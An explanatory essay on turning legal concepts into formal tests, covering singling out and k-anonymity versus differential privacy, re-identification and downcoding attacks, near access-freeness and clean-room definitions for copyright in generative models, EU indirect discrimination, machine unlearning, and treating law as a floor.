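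The attacker has to describe a row of the original data because the release may have no rows, as when it is a list of averages. The attacker also can't refer to a row by its position, such as "the seventh row", because a predicate can test only what a record contains.

It seems natural to say that a mechanism prevents singling out if nobody can isolate a row. No mechanism can achieve that. Take 365 people at random and assume that birthdays fall evenly across the year. Without seeing any release, an attacker can simply say "born on 15 March". The chance that one particular person has that birthday and the other 364 don't is about 0.1 percent. Any of the 365 could be that person, so the chance of isolating someone is

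365 · (1/365) · (364/365)^364 ≈ 0.37

A ban on isolation would prohibit publishing even a blank page, because an attacker could still succeed 37 percent of the time. A fair test has to measure how much the release improves the attacker's chances.

It also has to account for how specific the predicate is. The predicate's weight, w, is the share of the population that passes it. In a dataset of n rows, an attacker who sees nothing isolates a row with probability n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1). This baseline peaks at about 37 percent when w is 1/n, as when the predicate is a particular birthday and the dataset covers 365 people. It is lower when half the population passes the predicate, because many rows will almost certainly match, and when hardly anyone passes, because probably no row will.

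For a predicate that one person in a million satisfies, the baseline among 365 people is 0.04 percent. Cohen and Nissim give the example of someone born on 15 March who is a vegan, speaks Dutch and plays the piano professionally. An attacker who isolated a row with such descriptions 10 percent of the time would succeed less often than the birthday guesser, but could hardly have done so by chance and so must have learned something from the release.

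A mechanism is secure against predicate singling out if no attacker can isolate a row much more often than the baseline for predicates of the same kind. Cohen and Nissim focus on very specific predicates, for which the baseline is close to zero. Such a predicate probably fits only one person in the whole population, so it could help an attacker find that person elsewhere.

### Why k-anonymity fails

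Suppose a hospital releases 10,000 detailed records with k set to 12, so that each person shares the same published attributes with at least eleven others. In one group, twelve women share an age range, a region, an allergy and many other attributes, and only one person in a million in the general population fits the full description. Twelve people in a dataset of 10,000 can fit such a rare description because the software writes it after processing the records, using whatever those women have in common.

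The attacker now has a very specific description that fits twelve rows and needs one that fits a single row. Suppose the hospital removed birth months. The attacker can add "and born in March", which is true of roughly one person in twelve. The chance that exactly one of the twelve women was born in March is 12 · (1/12) · (11/12)^11, or about 38 percent. Only one person in 12 million fits the combined description, so an attacker who hadn't seen the release would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of isolating a row with it.

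A larger k barely helps. The same calculation gives 50 percent for groups of two, 41 percent for groups of five, and at least 37 percent for groups of any size. In the general proof, Cohen and Nissim replace the birth month with a random mathematical test on the whole record, so the attacker doesn't need to find a convenient attribute or know what the population looks like. Some software sorts the records and publishes the lowest and highest in each group as a range. Both ends are then real records, so the attacker succeeds every time.

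The proof assumes that records contain enough unpredictable detail and that at least one group isn't too large. The attack also depends on the software publishing specific descriptions. Cohen and Nissim expect that it usually will, because people who anonymise data try to keep as much information as they can, but they didn't measure this. The five-patient table from the Working Party's opinion would probably withstand the attack, since "male, born in 1957, postcode starting with 750" describes many people outside the table. The attack is a much bigger problem for detailed records, such as those companies keep about their users.

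### Why differential privacy suffices

Singling out resembles overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of its training data that don't hold for the wider population. A predicate that matches a row in the dataset but almost nobody in the population is such a quirk. Differential privacy limits how much any one row can affect the release, and researchers had already shown that this limit prevents overfitting. Cohen and Nissim used that result in their proof.

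If ε is 1 and δ is zero, an attacker's chance of isolating one of 365 people with a one-in-a-million predicate is at most 365 · 2.72 · (1/1,000,000), or about 0.1 percent. That is nearly three times the baseline but still tiny. The bound weakens as ε grows, so a developer who chooses a very large ε can't rely on the theorem.

The 2014 opinion from the Working Party had ranked the techniques the other way round:

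| Technique | Does it prevent singling out? Working Party | Does it prevent predicate singling out? Cohen and Nissim |
|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity | Yes | No |
| l-diversity and t-closeness, two stricter versions of k-anonymity | Yes | No |
| Differential privacy | Perhaps (singling out "may not" be a risk) | Yes |

In Cohen and Nissim's model, the attacker describes a row in the original data, where the k people who are indistinguishable in the published table still differ. The regulators' conclusion is understandable if one looks only at the published table. A developer who followed the 2014 ranking would have chosen the technique that fails Cohen and Nissim's test over the one that passes.

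Cohen and Nissim think it is hard to justify letting the regulators' verdict settle what "singling out" means, so that whatever k-anonymity prevents is singling out by definition. As far as they know, the regulators didn't base their verdict on any mathematical analysis. Cohen and Nissim also warn against defining privacy as whatever a favoured technique provides, because nobody could then discover that the technique doesn't work.

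### Combining releases

Releases that are each secure against predicate singling out can be insecure when combined. Publishing a single exact count is always secure under the definition. But suppose a statistics office answers many counting questions about the same 365 people. An attacker asks how many were born on 15 March. If the answer is zero or more than one, the attacker can try another date. If it is one, the attacker asks how many people born on 15 March are vegan, then how many speak Dutch, and so on. Each answer is zero or one and reveals one more fact about that person. If each fact is true of half the population and unrelated to the others, twenty such questions produce a description that fits about one person in 380 million.

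Statistics offices often suppress small counts, but this doesn't stop the attack. Cohen and Nissim show that the attacker can reword each question to also cover about half the dataset, then find the small count by subtracting one large count from another.

Even two releases can be enough. In a more artificial example, one mechanism releases a secret key derived from part of the dataset, and another releases a person's record encrypted with that key. Each release is safe by itself, but anyone who has both can read the record.

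Under differential privacy, by contrast, the privacy losses from separate releases add up in a known way. For that reason, Cohen and Nissim recommend using their own definition only to rule techniques out. To show that a technique is good enough, a developer has to prove more than protection against predicate singling out.

### Re-identifying EdX students

Defenders of k-anonymity had long answered critics by arguing that many of the known attacks targeted data that had not been properly de-identified, a pattern El Emam and colleagues had found in their 2011 review. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, tested this defence on data that experts had prepared to comply with FERPA.

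Harvard and MIT published records of 476,532 students who took courses on their online platform, EdX. Professors with expertise in privacy oversaw the work, and the universities' lawyers advised on it. The team made the data 5-anonymous for the set of courses each student took and, separately, for a student's demographic details and forum posts in each course, rather than for all the identifying attributes combined.

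When Cohen combined these attributes, 33,925 students, or 7.1 percent, were unique. Many students had left questions about themselves blank, so some of these students may not have been unique, but 9,125 would remain so whatever the missing answers were. The data also missed the team's own target, because after making the course lists 5-anonymous, the team deleted some rows to protect other attributes. This left 245 students with a list of courses that nobody else shared.

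Cohen then considered an employer who wants to know whether a job applicant has ever failed a course. LinkedIn users list the certificates they earned but rarely the courses they gave up. Cohen picked 135 students whose certificates, together with at most one demographic detail, made them unique, and searched for them with a one-month LinkedIn subscription that cost $119.95. The search found three students, all of whom had failed to complete at least one course. Cohen was roughly 90 to 95 percent confident in these matches but couldn't confirm them, because the university's ethics board had ruled out contacting the students. After Cohen reported the first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted version.

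Three out of 135 is a low success rate, particularly as Cohen chose students who were unusually exposed, though a company with wider access to LinkedIn might have found more. The experiment is good evidence that experts who follow the rules can still publish identifiable data. It is weaker evidence against k-anonymity itself, because the EdX team had left certificates out of its list of identifying attributes, and a defender could say the team only needed a longer list.

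### Downcoding

Taken to its limit, that defence means treating every attribute as identifying. Cohen's other attacks target this case. They rely on two common features of anonymisation software. It is often hierarchical, meaning that it blurs values in fixed steps, for example from city to country to continent. It is also often minimal, meaning that it never blurs a value more than necessary.

Suppose that minimal software publishes this table of four people with k set to 2:

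| Person | Over 65 | High income |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hidden | Hidden |
| B | Hidden | Hidden |
| C | Hidden | No |
| D | Hidden | No |

If C and D had both been over 65, or if neither had been, the software would have published that fact and left their rows identical. Since it hid their ages, exactly one of them must be over 65. The attacker now knows that the data includes one older person and one younger person without a high income, and has separated two people whom the software meant to keep indistinguishable. By the same reasoning, one of A and B is over 65 and one has a high income, though the attacker can't tell whether that is the same person.

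Cohen calls this downcoding, because the attacker turns generalized values back into more specific ones. The attack needs no outside information about the people in the table. It also works on l-diversity and t-closeness, since both reduce to k-anonymity when every attribute is identifying.

The four-person table leaks only a little, but Cohen proved that much larger leaks are possible. In one construction, people fall into clusters, and most members of a cluster have similar values. Some clusters contain exactly k people, one of whom is unusual on about half of the attributes. To make the group look uniform, the software has to widen the published range on exactly those attributes, which reveals where that person is unusual. With such data, the attacker almost always recovers hidden detail in a fixed fraction of all records, on at least three-eighths of the attributes in each affected record.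 In a more contrived construction, the attacker recovers every attribute of every record with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Downcoding attacks also strengthen the case based on singling out. Cohen concedes that the earlier attack on k-anonymity can be "unsatisfying", because an attacker who makes many guesses doesn't know which 37 percent of them are right. With downcoding, an attacker can produce many very specific descriptions at once and be almost certain that each one isolates a different person.

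The downcoding theorems prove that vulnerable datasets exist, but not that they are common. Cohen designed the data and the generalisation hierarchies for the proofs, which also assume minimal output, and knew of no free anonymisation package that guaranteed it. The LinkedIn search was a separate attack, so it doesn't show that downcoding works in practice, and Cohen left open whether anyone could demonstrate it on real data. Cohen replies that even a contrived example proves that k-anonymity relies on assumptions about the data that its users never state. That is a fair objection to promising anonymity whatever the dataset, but it matters less to a hospital that has carefully tested its own data.

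### Testing the legal concepts themselves

Researchers can apply the same method to the law's own concepts. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (Cohen, Altman and colleagues, 2024) lists properties that any sensible rule on anonymisation should have. For example, a rule should permit a release that contains no information and forbid one that reproduces the whole dataset. If it permits a release, it should also permit anything calculated from that release alone. It should apply in the same way to a table, a query system and a machine-learning model. For a trained model, this means assessing the training process as well as the finished model.

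The Working Party's inference criterion does badly on these tests. Its 2014 opinion described inference as deducing the value of one attribute from others with significant probability. On a strict reading, which goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1977, a data release must not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. That would ban practically all useful statistics, including those that link smoking to lung cancer.

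Softer versions allow beliefs to change a little. For example, if an observer thinks a man has a 15 percent risk of cancer, the study might be allowed to move that estimate by at most 1.5 percentage points. But then researchers could publish only findings that people already more or less believed. Cohen and colleagues recommend that regulators disregard inferences that would work equally well without the person's data, and the EDPB's 2026 draft takes the same approach.

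They checked eight ways of defining inference, singling out and linkability against eleven properties. K-anonymity lacked five of the properties and security against predicate singling out lacked two, while differential privacy had all eleven. That result is less surprising given that Nissim, who co-wrote the paper, helped invent differential privacy, and that several of the properties, such as safety under repeated releases, were already known strengths of it. A regulator who cared more about keeping individual records usable might have chosen different properties.

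### Objections to the model

A mechanism can be secure against predicate singling out and still fail to anonymise data, because an attacker may be able to link records or infer private facts without singling anyone out. The definition also assumes that rows are independent draws from one population, which isn't true of relatives in a hospital database. Cohen and Nissim accept these limits and claim only that their property is necessary, because a technique meant to anonymise any personal data against any attacker must at least work on random samples against an attacker who knows nothing else about the people in the dataset.

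Most of Cohen and Nissim's simplifications make the test easier to pass, so they don't weaken a proof that a technique fails. But they make it harder to pass by comparing an attacker only with others who use equally specific predicates, which nothing in the GDPR requires. They argue that without this restriction, a company could publish one customer's entire record 20 percent of the time and still pass, because 20 percent is less than 37 percent.

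A lawyer might also doubt that adding "born in March" to a list of attributes identifies anyone in the GDPR's sense, and doubt even more that the random mathematical test in the general proof does. Cohen and Nissim answer that regulators already treat any distinguishing set of traits as enough to identify someone, and that isolating a record can be a step towards something worse, such as linking it to a name or treating that person differently. Their answer is more convincing for the long, specific description that the attacker starts with than for the random test that completes it.

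The hardest phrase to model may be "means reasonably likely to be used". As Cohen and colleagues note, France's data protection authority requires anonymisation to make identification impossible in practice by any means. Draft UK guidance lets companies consider how likely anyone is to want to try. Under the British approach, a regulator could accept the theorem about k-anonymity and still decide that nobody would bother to attack a particular table. That decision wouldn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what a technique can guarantee in general, not the status of every table produced with it.

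Regulators don't have to adopt the model. Cohen and Nissim acknowledge that other definitions could fit the same legal text, and they invite people to propose them. A rival definition would at least be precise enough to compare with theirs, whereas the 2014 verdict included no testable definition.

Nissim and colleagues go further, recommending that future privacy regulations define the goal instead of listing approved techniques or identifiers to remove, so that experts can prove whether a new technique meets it. This would replace rules like HIPAA's Safe Harbor. Small clinics would then lose a test they can run with a simple script, unless vendors sold them software already proven to meet the goal.

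## The case that legal judgment cannot be reduced to a metric

Cohen and Nissim could prove theorems about singling out because whether a row has been isolated is a fact about data. Critics of formalization argue that no such fact settles many legal questions. Whether a passage infringes copyright depends on what its writer took, for what purpose and with what effect on the original's sales, and courts weigh these factors case by case. On the strict version of this view, no fixed metric can replace the court's judgment, however well its designers choose the threshold, because some of what the court considers isn't in the text or the model.

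Copyright is a demanding test of the claim, since computer scientists have proposed precise definitions for it and lawyers have answered them in detail.

### What a copyright court has to decide

Under US law, a person suing for infringement must prove copying, usually by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Only similarity in the author's original expression counts. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) explains that copyright doesn't cover ideas, facts or methods, so courts filter these out before comparing what remains. Little of a news report remains after this filtering, so its protection is "thin" and extends only to near-verbatim copying. A novel with well-developed characters has "thick" protection, and even a thorough rewording may infringe it. Protection can also change over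 time. A programming interface may lose it once a whole industry relies on the interface, while a fictional character may gain it as later stories develop the character.

Copying protected expression can be lawful if it is fair use. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, without a formula for combining them. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied recognisable parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody like theirs could be fair use. An ordinary pop song that copied the same parts would probably have infringed. According to *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), the purpose factor also covers the copier's motives and good conduct.

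*AMCR* (2025) describes a much simpler test, in which a system scores how similar a generated image is to a protected one and concludes that infringement has occurred if the score exceeds a threshold. A parody and an ordinary song that borrows the same lines could get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold low enough to catch a reworded novel would also block a fresh account of yesterday's news.

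The US Copyright Act doesn't define "copy" in a way that a programmer could simply adopt. It says that a work is "fixed" in a copy when it is embodied there by the author or under the author's authority. Read literally, this means that an unauthorised copy isn't a copy, so nobody can infringe by making one. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that courts have ignored this problem or never noticed it. To avoid the literal result, judges need to consider the law's purpose as well as its words. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a book only if extracting the book is straightforward. A developer could measure how many attempts extraction takes, but a court would still have to decide how many is too many.

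### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a more careful metric based on the two things a plaintiff has to prove, access and substantial similarity. Authors may lawfully write something that resembles a work they have never seen, so the metric compares a model with one that had no access to the work.

For each protected work C, a developer names a safe model, written safe_C, that trained without C. Given a prompt x, the real model produces an output y with probability p(y|x), and the safe model produces it with probability safe_C(y|x). The real model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt and every output,

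log₂ [ p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x) ] ≤ k

The largest value on the left is a measure of divergence, or how far apart the two models are. It is counted in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs in some set E, such as everything substantially similar to C, gives

p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E|x)

Suppose the safe model would output a passage from a novel with probability 2^−100, the chance that 100 fair coin tosses all land heads. If k is 20, the real model outputs the passage with probability at most 2^−80, which is less than one in a trillion trillion. If k is 80, the cap is about one in a million. If k is 100, the cap is 1, so the real model could output the passage every time.

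A user can bypass the comparison by pasting a poem into the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. The safe model will also repeat it, so the real model can do the same and still satisfy the definition. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, because nobody blames a word processor when its user pastes in a poem.

Near access-freeness constrains only a model's outputs. A model could hold its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy the definition, as long as it never reproduced a protected work. Differential privacy limits how much each training item can influence the model itself.

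### Splitting the training data

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If each protected work appears in only one half, one model was not trained on it and can serve as its safe model. When a work may appear in up to m items, the developer needs m + 1 parts to be sure that at least one lacks it.

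The developer then combines the two models, q₁ and q₂, by taking the lower of their two probabilities for each possible output and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose q₁ recites one memorized poem half the time, q₂ recites a different one half the time, and otherwise they write identically. Each poem has a probability of zero under the model that wasn't trained on it, so the combined model never recites either. Everything else becomes twice as likely as before, which makes k equal to 1.

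A variant uses a model trained on all the data but rejects any output that this model is far more likely to produce than the safe models are. To test this, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two photographs to a standard set of 50,000 small images. Without the filter, the model often reproduced them. With the filter and k set at 500, it reproduced neither in 2,000 attempts, and the filter rejected only 3.5 percent of images.

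A factor of 2^500 can be a useful limit despite its size. By a rough estimate, a model that had never seen a given photograph would reproduce it exactly with probability 2^−7680, and multiplying that probability by 2^500 still leaves it close to zero. But the estimate applies only to exact copies, and a cropped or recoloured photograph can also infringe.

Engineers still build to this property. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) pairs a powerful model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method blends the two models' predictions while limiting how far the result may drift from the small model. In tests on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the powerful model, it removed at least three quarters of the difference in measured copying between the two models. At that setting, 53 percent of the claims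 in biographies it wrote were accurate, against 9 percent for the small model alone, and it ran about 10 percent slower than Llama.

He and colleagues suggest choosing the reference model to match the developer's "compliance target", but they warn that meeting the property doesn't certify that an output is lawful. Their budget also grows with the length of the output, so a longer passage doesn't automatically get the stronger protection it would get under a fixed k.

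### Blocking lawful uses and permitting unlawful ones

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that near access-freeness and differential privacy measure the wrong thing. Both limit how much a work can influence a model or its outputs, while copyright law restricts only the unlicensed use of protected expression and encourages people to draw on everything else.

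The writer Jay Robert Nash published evidence that the man the FBI shot in 1934 wasn't the gangster John Dillinger. When CBS used the theory in a television show, the court found no infringement, because Nash had presented it as fact and copyright doesn't protect facts. If a model's training data contains the theory only in Nash's book, a safe model trained without the book would almost never produce it, so a near access-free model with a small k would almost never produce it either. The metric treats a fact that anyone may repeat in the same way as a paragraph that infringes copyright.

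The metric can also be too lenient. Andy Warhol made 16 works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince, though Goldsmith had agreed to only one illustration. A model trained on Warhol's portraits but not on the photograph might well output Goldsmith's protected composition, which could still infringe. If the safe model for the photograph was trained on the portraits and outputs the composition 10 percent of the time, even a k of zero allows the real model to do so just as often.

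Vyas and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested grouping related works so that they are left out of the training data together. But deciding which works share protected expression is a legal question. A small k doesn't rule out infringement either. Vyas and colleagues reason that leaking a few bits is unlikely to infringe, because copyright doesn't cover very short phrases. That is usually right, but a line as short as "E.T. phone home" may count as the heart of a work.

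A developer might try to permit lawful borrowing by choosing different safe models. Suppose the safe model for a song was trained on that song and writes only lawful parodies of it, producing one particular parody 1 percent of the time. The real model also has to stay close to the safe models for every other work. If the safe model for an unrelated novel wasn't trained on the song, it might produce the parody with probability 2^−100. With k at 20, the real model can then produce it with probability at most 2^−80, so the metric blocks a lawful parody because of an unrelated novel.

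Elkin-Koren and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It can be avoided only if every safe model, including the one meant to protect the song, has learned from the song. The developer would then need a safe model that already distinguishes parody from piracy, which is the judgment the metric was supposed to replace.

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object to the legal theory behind near access-freeness. A defendant who copied a work is still liable even if "you would have copied the work from somewhere else". Near access-freeness relies on a similar comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so at best it makes copying less likely, and it wouldn't help a developer whose model had copied something.

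### Verbatim copying from a near access-free model

Cohen (2026) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy the definition of near access-freeness and still let people copy its training data word for word.

The first proof uses the splitting method. In its example, a training procedure stores each work in a lookup table under a summary of its ideas. When a prompt matches a summary, the model prints the whole work, and otherwise it behaves normally. After the split, only q₁ has a particular book in its table, so it prints the book with probability 1 when given the summary. The other model, q₂, writes something of its own and would produce the book with probability only 2^−100.

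The combined model takes the lower probability for each output. This is 2^−100 for the book and zero for every other text, because q₁ always answers this prompt with the book. Rescaling then raises the book's probability to 1, so the model prints it every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem from Vyas and colleagues, because their method lets k vary with the prompt. For this prompt k is 100, which is too high to limit the book's probability, as in the earlier example.

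The prompt needn't contain any protected expression. Cohen's example is a request for rhyming advice about getting through life and coping with fear and loneliness, to which such a model could respond with the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

Requiring the same small k for every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because users can ask more than one question. Suppose a safe model answers every prompt with a coin toss, 0 or 1, while the real model answers the prompt "37" with the 37th bit of its training data. The real model is at most twice as likely as the safe model to give any answer, so k is only 1, yet a user can reconstruct the entire dataset by asking for each bit in turn. If k is 0.1, the model can give the right bit only about 54 percent of the time, but the user can still recover it by repeating the question and taking the majority answer. Predicate singling out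 has a similar weakness, since releases that are secure individually can be insecure together.

No sensible developer would build either of these models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many ordinary settings. But some practical evidence counts against it. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator, in which repeated prompting raised the chance of copying a target image from 0.40 to 13.64 percent, or from 8.52 to 77.36 percent with specially optimised prompts. Li and colleagues fixed the share of outputs that the filter accepts instead of fixing k. Cohen considers this difference important because the theorem about the original filter doesn't directly apply to the altered one, but still regards the results as strong evidence that the original has weaknesses.

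### Copying in a clean room

Cohen proposes a different definition that focuses on the user. Anyone can make a model reproduce a text by supplying it and asking for it back, so a realistic guarantee should protect people who aren't trying to copy.

The idea comes from clean-room design, a practice in reverse engineering. A company gives its engineers a description of what a rival's product does but never lets them see the product. If their version resembles the original, it can't be because they copied it.

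For a generative model, the clean room is a hypothetical in which the model is retrained without a protected work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, when working with this retrained model in their usual way, they would have a probability of at most β of producing something substantially similar to the removed work, or to any other protected work that the training data doesn't draw on. This has to hold whichever protected work is removed. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying when they use the real model.

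This definition covers everything a user does, so a user can't evade it by splitting a request into a million prompts. It also handles the Warhol case, because removing Goldsmith's photograph means removing the portraits too.

Cohen proved that differentially private training meets the definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any one protected work. Differential privacy limits the influence of single items, so a verse that appeared in fifty items could still leave a strong trace. For a golden dataset that draws on N protected works, the user's risk of copying is at most

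κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

With 20,000 works, an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, the model multiplies the user's clean-room risk of copying by at most about 54,000. A clean-room risk of one in a billion then becomes at most about 0.005 percent in reality, and a risk of one in a million becomes at most about 5 percent. With 200,000 works and an ε of 5, the multiplier is nearly 30 million, so the formula gives no limit below 100 percent for the user whose clean-room risk is one in a million.

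Cohen guesses that a conscientious person could reduce their clean-room risk to between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this. Cohen bases this guess mainly on the observation that people manage to be original every day despite everything they have read and seen.

Golden datasets are hard to make too. Two parodies of the same album cover may both contain its protected expression, so removing identical files isn't enough. Cohen thinks specialists could assemble a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items at considerable cost, which might be enough to adapt an existing model to a new task. But that model would also need a clean origin, and Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train one from scratch.

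### Does the clean room rescue formalization?

Cohen agrees with Elkin-Koren and colleagues that no formula can replace copyright law, and calls the opposite view a straw man. Cohen's proofs take three legal concepts as given: which works are substantially similar, which parts of a work are mere ideas, and which works derive from which. Cohen does not define how to compute any of them and says that precise definitions may be impossible.

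That concedes the objection about infringement itself, but a conditional promise remains. If lawyers can establish which training items derive from the same protected work, and the developer trains with enough privacy, then a careful user runs a limited risk. This promise is still useful because deciding whether two album covers share protected expression is much easier than judging in advance every image a model might produce.

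Cohen chooses a definition that is too strict over one that is too lenient, because a guarantee has to cover every infringement. Researchers make the same choice when they model privacy law more strictly than any court would read it. In copyright, however, strictness works against one of the law's own aims. The US Constitution allows Congress to grant copyright to promote progress, and people make progress partly by reusing others' facts and ideas. A differentially private model with a small ε can't reliably report Nash's theory about Dillinger if only one book in its training data contains it.

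Defenders of metrics reply that a popular model produces far more text in a day than any court could read, so its developer needs some automatic test. Elkin-Koren and colleagues acknowledge that vague standards lead to inconsistent rulings and discourage lawful uses, and they suggest using metrics as evidence about originality. For instance, software could measure how common a plot element is across existing works, and a court could treat a very common one as unoriginal. This measure still needs interpretation, since an expression may be common only because so many people copied it.

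Another option is to change the law to fit a formal test. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose that an output should infringe a work if the system couldn't have generated it without that work in its training data. They want to cover AI systems that imitate an artist's style without copying content, which the existing test of substantial similarity handles badly. But they show that the rule's effect depends on how people create. If highly unusual works are rare enough, a growing body of training data eventually makes every work dispensable, and the rule stops restricting anything. If unusual works keep appearing often enough, the rule can restrict AI systems indefinitely.

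Under Cohen's more modest practical proposal, a company that offers a model would promise to pay for any infringement if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could examine the data and testify in court about how often the work appeared. That count would determine who pays, but a judge or jury would still decide whether anyone had infringed.

### Contextual equality in EU law

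European equality law raises the same difficulty. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined how courts decide whether an apparently neutral rule discriminates indirectly, by putting a protected group at a particular disadvantage. They found that the EU's Court of Justice has no fixed threshold for the size of the disadvantage. Judges also decide case by case which groups to compare and which statistics to accept. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and argue that no fairness metric can automate it.

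In one British case, the outcome depended not only on the size of a disparity but also on how long it lasted and whether the government could justify it. Under a rule from 1985, most employees could complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In that year, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met the requirement. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that this gap didn't look considerable, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for long. Britain's highest court then found, by a majority, that the gap had been persistent enough to count, but it upheld the rule because the government had an adequate justification. A developer who tested only the 1985 figures would have learned very little about whether the gap would count or whether the rule would be justified. The American four-fifths rule of thumb wouldn't have flagged the figures, since the women's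 rate was 89 percent of the men's.

Wachter and colleagues still recommend a metric, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people a system rejects with its share of those it accepts, within sets of otherwise comparable people. They want it to give courts consistent evidence and leave the verdict to judges. But the result can depend on who counts as comparable. If an employer unfairly puts women in lower job grades, comparing women only with men in the same grade will hide the problem.

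### Machine unlearning

A developer who receives a request to erase someone's data may have already trained a model on it. Retraining a large model for each request would cost too much, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, a group of techniques for making a model act as though it had never seen certain data. Unlearning looks like a natural engineering target for the GDPR's right to erasure and copyright complaints.

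*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues, argues that "machine unlearning" can mean either removing the influence of particular training data from a model's weights or keeping certain content out of its outputs. Achieving one goal doesn't achieve the other, and a legal claim may require either or both.

Suppose a film studio demands that a developer remove Spider-Man from an image generator, and the developer retrains the model without any frames from the films. The model may still be able to draw the character because it learned from fan art and photos of toys and people in costumes. To delete those images too, someone would have to decide which red-and-blue figures are close enough to count, which is again a question of substantial similarity. If the developer filters the outputs instead, the filter can stop most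 of the drawings, but what the model learned from the films stays in its weights.

The same split affects privacy. If a woman asks a company to erase her address, an output filter may keep its chatbot from revealing the address, but someone who obtains the weights might still extract it. Retraining without her record would remove what the model learned from that record, but the chatbot could still give out her address if it also appeared in a neighbour's record.

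## The case for treating the law as a floor

A woman who asks a company to erase her address may be hiding from a violent former partner. She needs to know that he can't get it from the company's chatbot, whether the model learned it from her record or from a neighbour's. People who treat the law as a floor would have the developer base its target on the harm she fears, so that nobody could find her through the model. The developer would still have to obey erasure law, but it couldn't treat a correctly handled request as proof that she was safe.

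Proponents of treating the law as a floor make two independent arguments. The first is that legislators and courts recognize fewer harms than people suffer, so a developer can meet every legal requirement and still hurt someone. The second is that once companies aim for a legal threshold, meeting it becomes weaker evidence of the property it was meant to measure. This would remain a problem even if the law covered every harm.

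### Why compliance doesn't rule out negligence

American accident law already treats most safety statutes as a minimum. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of that law, anyone who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if legislators designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that resulted and to protect the kind of person who was hurt. Someone who obeys the statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more.

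Geistfeld's *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014) traces this rule to an 1892 Supreme Court case about a railroad crossing. The railroad had taken the precautions a statute required, but the Court held that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance how much care every crossing would need. In *Campbell v. Fong Wan*, a California court similarly rejected the argument that the state's safety orders were the only standard for building scaffolding.

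Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and sank two of the barges. The tugs' masters had missed the evening forecast because their personal radio receivers weren't working. The tugs' owner, like all but one shipping line, hadn't supplied any. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, still held the tugs liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A federal statute on ships' radios dealt with transmitters for calling for help, so Judge Hand found it irrelevant to whether a tug needed a receiver to hear about storms.

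Geistfeld uses a formula to explain how a court can respect a legislature's judgment and still find a compliant product defective. Courts usually expect a manufacturer to take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the expected harm it would prevent, PL, which is the probability of an injury multiplied by its cost. If a product creates two risks, the test becomes

B < PL₁ + PL₂

Legislators may have considered only some of a product's risks when they set a safety standard. Suppose a change to a car's bonnet costs $30 and would prevent, on average, $20 of injuries to people in the car and $25 of injuries to pedestrians. Legislators who considered only the people in the car would have good reason not to require the change, because it costs more than the $20 of injuries it would prevent. A court that also considers pedestrians could find the car defective without the change, because it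 would prevent $45 of injuries in total. Geistfeld argues that courts can accept compliance as a full defence where regulators have weighed all the risks at issue. An AI developer can likewise ask which harms the drafters of any legal threshold weighed.

### Privacy harms that courts overlook

Courts developed these rules mainly for physical injuries, and people who suffer other kinds of harm often struggle to bring a claim. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) describes how American courts dismiss privacy cases because the plaintiffs can't show a financial or physical loss. In one case, a pilot sued after one federal agency gave another the records showing that he had HIV. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that emotional distress alone didn't count as the "actual damages" he had to prove under the Privacy Act of 1974. In 2016 the Court held that federal courts can dismiss a case because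 the plaintiff hasn't proved harm, even when Congress has allowed people to sue without proving it.

Citron and Solove sort privacy harms into seven types, and argue that courts should recognize all of them in most cases:

| Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical | A stalker kills a woman after a data broker sells him the address of her workplace |
| Economic | A thief takes out a loan in someone else's name |
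| Reputational | Neighbours shun a man after a website publishes his old medical records |
| Psychological | Unwanted calls disturb someone every evening |
| Autonomy | A company shares data that it had promised to keep private |
| Discrimination | An employer rejects an applicant after buying data about her health |
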